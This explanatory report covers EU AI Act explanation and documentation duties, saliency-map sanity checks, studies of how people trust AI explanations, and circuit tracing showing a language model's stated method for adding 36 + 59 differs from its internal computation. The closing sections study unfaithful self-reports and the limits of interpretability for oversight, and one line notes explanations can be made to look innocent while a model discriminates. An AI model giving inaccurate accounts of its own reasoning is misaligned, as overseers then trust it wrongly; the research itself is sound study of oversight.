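Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower its accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight. When appropriate, the instructions also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

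The bank might learn from the instructions that the score is less accurate for self-employed people, and its employees could then check those applicants' files more carefully. But the instructions describe the system in general and would not explain any single refusal. Two required items come closer to doing so, though both apply only "where applicable". One is a description of the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, and the other is information that helps the deployer interpret the output. If a system outputs only a number, its provider may have no explanation feature to describe, but the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output still applies.

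The bank's answer to the applicant therefore depends partly on what the software company knew. If the company had never noticed that its model relied on Marsh's name, the instructions would not mention it, and the bank might unknowingly pass on a false explanation.

### What national authorities can see

A provider must write technical documentation for a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and must keep the documentation up to date. Under Article 11, the documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, organizations that assess products before sale. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's general logic and architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the tests, with signed and dated reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

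An authority could find information in this file that no applicant's explanation would contain. Annex IV asks for the system's accuracy on particular groups and for the measures used to detect discriminatory effects. If Marsh worked at a branch with mostly minority customers, a good test might show that the model's output favored refusal unusually often for that group, even if nobody knew why. Under Article 77 as amended in 2026, national bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can also get this documentation through the authority that supervises the system.

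For a bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as its tasks require. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests based on the provider's data and documentation have failed to settle the matter.

These conditions protect the source code, which may not contain what an auditor is looking for. In a machine-learning system, the code may show how the developers trained the model but not what it learned. The association between Marsh and default is in the model's learned parameters, which Article 74 does not mention by name. The training data also contains evidence of it. The supervisor could notice the pattern without reading any code by counting the defaults in the files that mention each clerk, but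 would still have to test whether the model used it.

### What the AI Office can see

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XI, it must include the model's architecture, number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Providers must also give separate information about the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. Providers of openly released models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

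The Commission can request further information under Article 91. If that information isn't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. The Commission's more detailed rules, adopted in July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, also mention the model's weights. Evaluators may receive permission to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, and the Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If the integrity of the evaluation requires it, the Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

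This is white-box access, so the evaluators can test the provider's account of the model or do without it. But they still need a method for understanding the model's internals, which access alone does not provide.

### No duty to explain the internal computation

None of these information duties requires a provider to state which computations inside a model produced its outputs, although some of the wording might suggest otherwise.

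Annex IV comes closest, because it requires the documentation to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". If these are the model's learned parameters, the provider would have to say what each one does, which nobody could do for a model with billions of them. The phrase also appears among the design specifications, next to what the system is "designed to optimise for", which suggests that it concerns what the developers intended. The software company could then truthfully write that its model reads file notes for signs of payment trouble, without mentioning Marsh.

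The documentation required by the same annex could fully describe a simple model. The "general logic" of the scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt fits on one line, and that line is the whole computation. For more complex models, a description of the general logic leaves out part of the computation.

Article 13 doesn't clearly require an account of how the model computed an output, although a strict reader might argue that a deployer can't interpret the output without one. The article asks for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and a deployer can often use a system responsibly if it knows the error rates and the situations in which the system fails, as doctors do with many blood tests.

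Article 75a, which the EU added in July 2026, is a more serious challenge. It lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power covers most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office could presumably use it to ask what happened inside a chatbot when it gave a particular answer. But the company doesn't have to provide such an explanation until the AI Office asks, and it can't provide one that its own researchers don't have. During inspections, the AI Office can impose daily penalties to obtain correct and complete explanations, but it would still need some way to recognize a plausible explanation that was false.

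A general duty to explain fully how a model works internally would probably do little good at present. Companies could not comply for their largest models and would be tempted to submit explanations that only appeared to comply.

### The dates after the Omnibus

As of December 2026, the Act's rules for general-purpose models are much further along than its rules for high-risk systems. The documentation duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025. The powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026 under Article 113, and the Commission's detailed rules on access followed on 10 August.

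The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July. It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. Articles 11 and 13 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

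Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth. If Article 86 already binds the bank, the bank has to explain its decisions sixteen months before the software company has to provide instructions.

The bank has two arguments that it isn't bound yet. The first is that Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The second, stronger argument is that the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this covers every privately used high-risk system running in December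 2026. The bank could refuse to explain its decisions under Article 86 now, and keep refusing after December 2027 for as long as it kept the old model. The Act sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

A court might reject that reading, because it would leave Article 86 in force for sixteen months with almost nothing to apply to. Until a court rules, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. Similarly, national supervisors may request source code under Article 74 only to check requirements that do not apply yet.

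### One record for several questions

*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes an alternative to writing a separate explanation for each audience. It begins with an example in which a developer and a regulator study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. Measures such as faithfulness compare the plot with the model, but the two people disagree because they have different questions about it.

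The paper compares this with a problem in the philosophy of science. On the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. But a sound derivation may not answer the question someone asked. For example, a bank could correctly derive an applicant's score from its formula without answering the applicant's question about why a colleague with the same salary got the loan.

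The proposed remedy is "hospitality", a property of the record of a decision. A hospitable record contains answers to several legitimate questions about one case, all drawn from the same decision. It marks each answer and shows where the answers differ. For the refused loan, the answer to "What counted against me?" would be the clerk's name. The answer to "What would have changed the result?" might be an income of $200,000. Both answers are true, and the record would show them side by side.

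Such a record would address a weakness in the Act. The bank writes the applicant's explanation and the software company writes the authority's documentation, but nothing in Article 86 or Annex IV requires the two to match. The bank could cite the rent as the reason for its decision while a test report in the supervisor's files showed that the rent hardly mattered. With a shared record, anyone allowed to read both answers would notice the conflict. Trade secrets could still keep the applicant from seeing the whole record, as they can under the GDPR.

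An overseer would still have to check whether the answers were true. If the bank filled in the record using an attribution method that wrongly highlighted the rent, the applicant, the employee and the auditor would all get consistent but misleading answers. Somebody also has to think of a question before using the record to answer it, and nobody at the bank had thought to ask about Marsh.

Neither an accurate notice nor a record of one decision can show a pattern across applicants, although a common format would make records easier to compare. Overseers of general-purpose models often want to know how a model would behave in situations that have not yet occurred. Those situations have produced no decisions to record, so evaluators need access to the model itself.

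## Image explanations and user studies: when a convincing explanation is wrong

An evaluator with white-box access to an image classifier can produce a heat map, called a saliency map, for any of its decisions within seconds. Checking whether the map reflects how the model works is harder. By 2018 researchers had devised many ways to compute saliency maps. They often judged the maps by eye, so a map that covered the bird in a photograph of a bird looked correct.

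In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a model had learned and found that some saliency maps hardly changed.

### Two tests for heat maps

Most of the methods they tested start from the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for "bird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and Integrated Gradients does the same with gradients averaged over small steps from a blank image to the real one. Guided BackProp calculates the gradient backward through the network but discards negative values on the way. GradCAM uses only the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns, so its maps are coarse. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided BackProp map to get finer detail.

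For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, took 17 steps. At the end, the network had the same architecture but none of its learned weights.

For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labeled 7. They trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images. It could only do this by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a map explains how digits relate to their labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

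The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed practically the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided BackProp map, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge. Their maps give positive scores to pixels that count toward the answer and negative scores to pixels that count against it. Randomizing the weights scrambled the signs almost at once, so the new maps showed no agreement with the original in a numerical comparison that included the signs. However, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps.

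An invented strip of five pixels across a handwritten digit shows how an outline can survive:

| | Background | Background | Stroke | Stroke | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel brightness | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient, random weights | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
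| Gradient × input, random weights | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The random gradient is unrelated to digits, but multiplying it by the background pixels, which are zero, removes it everywhere except on the stroke. Both maps therefore show only the stroke. The minus sign is the only clue that something is wrong, and a heat map of absolute values would not show it.

Outlines can also come from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

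Σ *a*(*i*+*k*, *j*+*l*) · *w*(*k*, *l*), where *k* and *l* each take the values −1, 0 and 1

Here *w* stands for the filter's nine weights, and *a* is 1 where the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of plain sky, the nine values of *a* are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the values differ, so the gradient does too. The edge can therefore show up in the saliency map even when the weights are random. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

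People already believe that a bird classifier should base its decision on the bird, so they take a map showing the bird's outline as confirmation. To notice the problem, they would need to see the randomized network's map beside it.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a method's maps are faithful. A program that turned a network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass both tests, because different weights would give different dots. Failing them can still rule a method out for tasks such as debugging.

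Later researchers adopted the tests as a routine check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to models that locate objects in a picture, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used weight randomization to check a new kind of classifier. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), notes that some methods that fail the tests do very well on other measures. For example, in the brain-scan data in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM were among five methods, out of 16, that scored relatively high for truthfulness. A good score on one faithfulness test is therefore weak evidence when the method has failed another.

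### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Heat maps have exposed real faults, such as the cancer model's reliance on a hospital's name. In another well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help someone who does not yet suspect a spurious cue. Overseers face this problem. In the paper's example, an engineer must check a knee arthritis model without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

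The researchers deliberately built faulty models for estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. For each task, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images for one class. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then reassigned to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

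They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produced heat maps. Concept activation used a method called TCAV to measure how strongly a class depended on a concept the user had defined with example images. Training-point ranking listed the training images that most influenced a decision.

For the heat maps, they measured similarity on a scale where identical images score 1. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. These are the results for bone age and the hospital tag:

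| Images compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the model did not use it, so an auditor could easily conclude that a sound model was relying on the tag. Guided BackProp scored highest in both cases, as expected, because it traces edges and a printed tag has very sharp ones. For the blurred background, the best of the four methods scored only 0.21 on the first comparison.

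The untagged X-rays represent the situation of an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has no tagged images. Three of the methods produced rather different maps for the two models, but an auditor usually has only one model and so can't make that comparison. A heat map of an image without a tag also cannot highlight the tag.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them directly, and it gave fewer false alarms. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist and finger joints, they couldn't distinguish the spurious model from the normal one. An automated variant, which finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples. Training-point ranking could also reveal the tag, but only if the user started with a tagged image and noticed that the top-ranked images had tags too.

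The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
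|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people more cautious about it, but their rating of 3 was neutral and would not stop a release. People who saw influential training images gave everything a 3. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the normal model below the spurious one.

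In an audit, therefore, even many sensible-looking explanations are not evidence that a model is sound. The bank's auditor could read attributions for a thousand files that Marsh never handled and find nothing wrong. Even a file that mentioned Marsh would help only if the auditor asked why a clerk's name affected the model's output.

Once the auditor suspects Marsh, they can also test this more directly by adding the name to files from other clerks and counting how many approvals turn into refusals, as the researchers did with the tag. This test requires no explanation method and avoids the false alarms that heat maps produce. Forming the suspicion is harder, and may require knowing how the bank collected its data or comparing refusal rates across branches.

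*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score all kinds of explanation methods on cues the user does not know about, and concludes, less pessimistically, that some may be effective after all. A later study by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, found that two of six methods were highly sensitive to a known spurious cue in chest X-rays. Auditors would therefore have to test their chosen method on models with planted faults before relying on it. Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues concern image classifiers, and their results may not carry over to language models.

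### How readers respond

Overseers can also misread an explanation that is accurate. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists used two popular tools. One was SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features. The other fits generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature that a reader can inspect. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. The participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

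A GAM's curves are the model itself, so unfaithful explanations can't be the only cause. The participants' jobs include catching faults, and if they misread the charts, a loan applicant is unlikely to do better.

Later evidence is mixed. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) studied users of LIME and SHAP. Six participants said that SHAP's information about misclassified examples confused them further, but the SHAP users who felt confident tended to answer correctly.

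Some explanations gain trust without containing any information. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether Langer's "placebic" effect also occurs with software. In their lab study, 30 people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received sentences that only had the form of an explanation. Participants reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

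In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts recognize a bad explanation, using 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. The participants imagined that they were advising an organization on whether to adopt image classifiers that were all 97% accurate. For each classifier, they saw a heat map and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers had invented both, drawing each map over either the right or the wrong part of the image and setting the scores to extremes such as 0.05 and 0.95.

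One task was to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays, which the doctors could do and the students could not. In another, the researchers reversed the roles by teaching only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies. In a third, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species. Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). These are the average differences for the X-rays:

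| What changed | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Map moved from the wrong area to the right one, high faithfulness score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Map moved from the wrong area to the right one, low faithfulness score | +1.11 | 0 |
| Faithfulness score raised from low to high, map on the right area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Faithfulness score raised from low to high, map on the wrong area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

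Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether a map matches what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, because all eight comparisons across the three tasks showed a statistically significant effect of the map's position. (The paper gives its threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.) The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, because only one of four comparisons was significant and the students barely responded to anything on the X-rays.

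The experts were sometimes right to ignore the score. If a faithful map shows that a classifier uses the wrong part of the lung, a doctor should reject the classifier. But it is a mistake to recommend a classifier because of a well-placed map with a faithfulness score of 0.05, since that map is no evidence of which part of the image the classifier uses. The doctors trusted these maps 0.82 points less than faithful ones, but the difference just missed statistical significance. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats". In practice, doctors would rarely see a faithfulness score.

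*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* draws on a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 scans, saw a working model's grade with a heat map, and then gave a final grade. They also rated from 0 to 10 how well the map matched their own judgment. The average rating was 6.45 when their final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it did not. Convincing maps may have persuaded surgeons to agree with the model, but surgeons who already agreed may have liked its map better for that reason.

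Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In a 308-person experiment that Sunnie Kim and colleagues presented in 2025, explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that including sources is useful, since readers can check them. However, a correct source supports the answer without showing how the model arrived at it.

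### The dispute over plausibility

Many researchers still treat plausibility as something to improve. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against this even for explanations that are reasonably faithful. If a developer switches to a more plausible explanation method without changing the model, the model makes just as many errors, but more of them come with convincing explanations. Among 16 heat-map methods applied to brain scans, those with higher average plausibility also produced more convincing explanations for wrong answers. This is partly true by definition, and the methods also differed in faithfulness, but a developer who chose the method that looks best would still get more convincing explanations for the model's errors.

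An example with numbers illustrates the paper's proof that a person and an AI can together beat the better of them alone only if explanations are more convincing when the AI is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. Let *r* be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong answers. If the person decides alone after rejecting an answer, and is equally accurate on all cases, then

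joint accuracy = *a* · *r* + *h* · [*a* · (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) · (1 − *w*)]

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%:

| Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Joint accuracy | AI errors accepted per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally convincing for right and wrong answers | 80% | 80% | 78% | 16 |
| More convincing for all answers | 95% | 95% | 79.5% | 19 |
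| Convincing mainly for right answers | 90% | 30% | 87.4% | 6 |

Making every explanation more convincing helps slightly here, because the AI is more accurate than the person. But accuracy can't exceed the 80% that the AI achieves alone, and the person accepts more of the AI's errors. The paper also argues from theories of trust that someone who later discovers that a convincing explanation supported a wrong answer may stop trusting the whole system, but it doesn't test this experimentally.

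Implausible explanations can still help users catch some of a model's errors if they tend to appear when the model is wrong. On the brain scans, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Training a model so that its explanations match human reasons can also improve what the model learns, but it doesn't improve how well anyone can explain the model.

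Plausible explanations can be harmful by design as well as by accident, since someone can make post-hoc explanations look innocent while the model discriminates.

The case for plausibility is that people have to understand an explanation for it to help them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can make sense of an explanation only if it is plausible, and can use it only if they can make sense of it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes further and calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a goal because plausible explanations are easier to accept and interpret.

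*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) applies the argument to explanations written by language models. It reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithms work, and it recommends explanations that fit the user's situation over exhaustive technical detail. It also cautions that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or even factually true. This matters for affected people like the Austrian phone customer, who needed to know what had actually lowered her score, though not the formula behind it.

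Much of the disagreement comes from using "plausibility" for two different properties. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists comprehensibility, or how easy an explanation is to understand, separately from coherence, or how well it fits what the reader already knows. The arguments for plausibility mostly support comprehensibility, but the usual measures, such as overlap with words or regions that people have marked, test coherence.

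An explanation can be comprehensible without being coherent. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a model that has to tell bees from flies and whose heat map highlights a flower. The map alone is baffling, but with a caption saying that the highlighted feature is a flower, a reader at once understands that the model is using the wrong evidence. "The note was written by Marsh" is just as easy to understand, but it would score zero for overlap with the words the bank's staff had marked.

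Comprehensibility can still conflict with faithfulness, because a shorter explanation leaves things out. Liao and colleagues suggest that a layperson using an AI for decisions may accept a somewhat less faithful explanation if it is shorter, while an engineer looking for a fault may not. So a bank can reasonably give an applicant four reasons out of thirty. But replacing Marsh with the missed rent payments would make the explanation easier to believe without making it shorter or clearer.

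## A language model's account of how it adds two numbers

People can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer, and the reply is usually easy to read. Checking whether the reply is true requires comparing it with what happened inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic and studied its Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024.

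Researchers asked a language model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, and the arithmetic is correct. But when they traced the computation behind that answer, they found that the model had used a different method.

### Two paths to 95

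The trace has two main paths, which run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, and favors answers near 92. The other determines the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favors answers that end in 5.

The two paths together single out one answer, which neither could do alone. The numbers ending in 5 nearest to the estimate of 92 are 85, 95 and 105, which differ from it by 7, 3 and 13. Because they are ten apart, the estimate can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction and still be closest to the right answer. An estimate of 89 would be too low, since it is closer to 85 than to 95. Within the model, each path raises the scores of some answers, and 95 is the one raised by both. The model doesn't literally measure the distances between numbers.

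Even this account leaves out a third path of intermediate precision, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method.

The model's explanation was partly right, because the model does combine the 6 with the 9. Like many people, it has memorized the sums of single-digit pairs. But the trace has no step that carries a 1. Instead, the rough estimate determines the tens digit.

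Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed step by step. Nothing forces an explanation learned from human justifications to match the model's calculation.

### How researchers make the trace

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons, processes the information at each token. Inspecting single neurons reveals little, because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things.

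The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the MLPs' output using units that are easier to interpret, called features. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the model, not an input such as an applicant's income. They trained the network to match the MLPs closely while using few features at a time. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For addition, they could be more exact by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated each feature.

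Replacing the MLPs with the features produces a "replacement model", which only approximates the original. For Haiku, the features' reconstruction error was 21.7%. On a smaller test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half the cases, though this test left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. To study a particular prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original and add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the two models. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody knows what the error nodes represent.

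The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with a node for each active feature and arrows for the effects of features on each other and on the answer. The strength of an arrow is

strength = activity of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If the feature for "6 + 9" had an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to the feature for "sum ends in 5", it would contribute 1.2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program deletes the less important nodes and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

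The adding-up rule explains why the model needs a feature for the pair 6 and 9 before it can have one for sums that end in 5. Suppose a single feature read two digits *x* and *y* directly and became active whenever its input, *a*(*x*) + *b*(*y*), was positive. To recognize sums of 5, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[*a*(1) + *b*(4)] + [*a*(2) + *b*(3)] = [*a*(1) + *b*(3)] + [*a*(2) + *b*(4)]

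If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model has to detect particular pairs before combining them.

### Changing the answer from inside

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the hypothesis in Haiku itself by switching the activity of a group of features from positive to negative and recording the new answer.

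| Features reversed | Haiku's answer | Answer if the other last digit counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | – |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 | 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 | 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2 |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into answers such as 98 and 91. The 98 is consistent with the model using the remaining digit twice, but the 91 is not. These answers also don't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1. The effects on other features are better evidence of whether the model carries. Reversing a last-digit feature suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact, while reversing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. If the model carried a 1, the tens would depend on the result for the ones, and the two would be harder to separate.

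The trace also led Lindsey and colleagues to discover that the feature for "6 + 9" was active in texts that contain no sums, which the model's explanation gave no reason to expect. One of these texts cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicted that year. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

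### What each account is good for

The schoolbook explanation is better for a pupil because it teaches a method that works for numbers of any length, and a person can check each step on paper. Someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right can also check it this way. The method correctly justifies the answer, even though the model did not use it to find the answer.

The model's account of how it adds becomes misleading when someone uses it to judge the model. A system that carried digits correctly could add two thirty-digit numbers as reliably as two short ones, but one that combines memorized pairs with rough estimates might not. An overseer who believed the account could therefore trust the model too much.

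The two accounts also suggest different mistakes. Someone who adds by carrying may forget the carried 1 and get 85. On the two-path account, a poor estimate could produce either 85 or 105, and a fault in the last-digit path could produce 94 or 98. An overseer could test these predictions by collecting the model's wrong answers. The experiments with reversed features are only a partial test, because they show how the answer changes when researchers interfere, but not which sums the model gets wrong by itself.

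### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published cases from that quarter and call these cases a biased sample. Even in these cases, they say they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. For example, their addition trace begins once the model is already adding, and they don't explain how the model recognizes that a journal citation calls for addition.

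A more serious gap is that the method copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so the graph can leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which of three years the Second World War ended in, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" showed that the model had picked up a signal marking B as correct, but not how it had recognized 1945 as the right year.

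In other cases, the error nodes hide the computation. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where an answer depends on a feature that something else has switched off. For example, Haiku can invent a fact partly because its "can't answer" features are not active enough.

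Human judgment adds further errors. The researchers at first mistook the "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature when they looked only at sample texts. They noticed the mistake because they could check every possible sum. They can't check features related to refusing a request as completely, and they expect those labels to be much worse.

The tests with altered features are also less strict than they may look. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layers where the change has the greatest effect. They also compared the replacement model with the original more systematically. A change in one layer had similar effects on the next layer in both models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the effects point in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over more layers.

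The trace is still a more faithful account of the sum than the model's own explanation, because it predicted much of what happened when researchers altered the model. But an overseer needs more than that. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily miss one. Adebayo and colleagues' image studies led to the same caution about heat maps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that tests of behavior miss.

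### Training and testing self-reports

Tracing takes skilled work. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though validation can take longer. An accurate self-report would take seconds, so researchers have tried to find out whether models have any reliable access to their own internal states.

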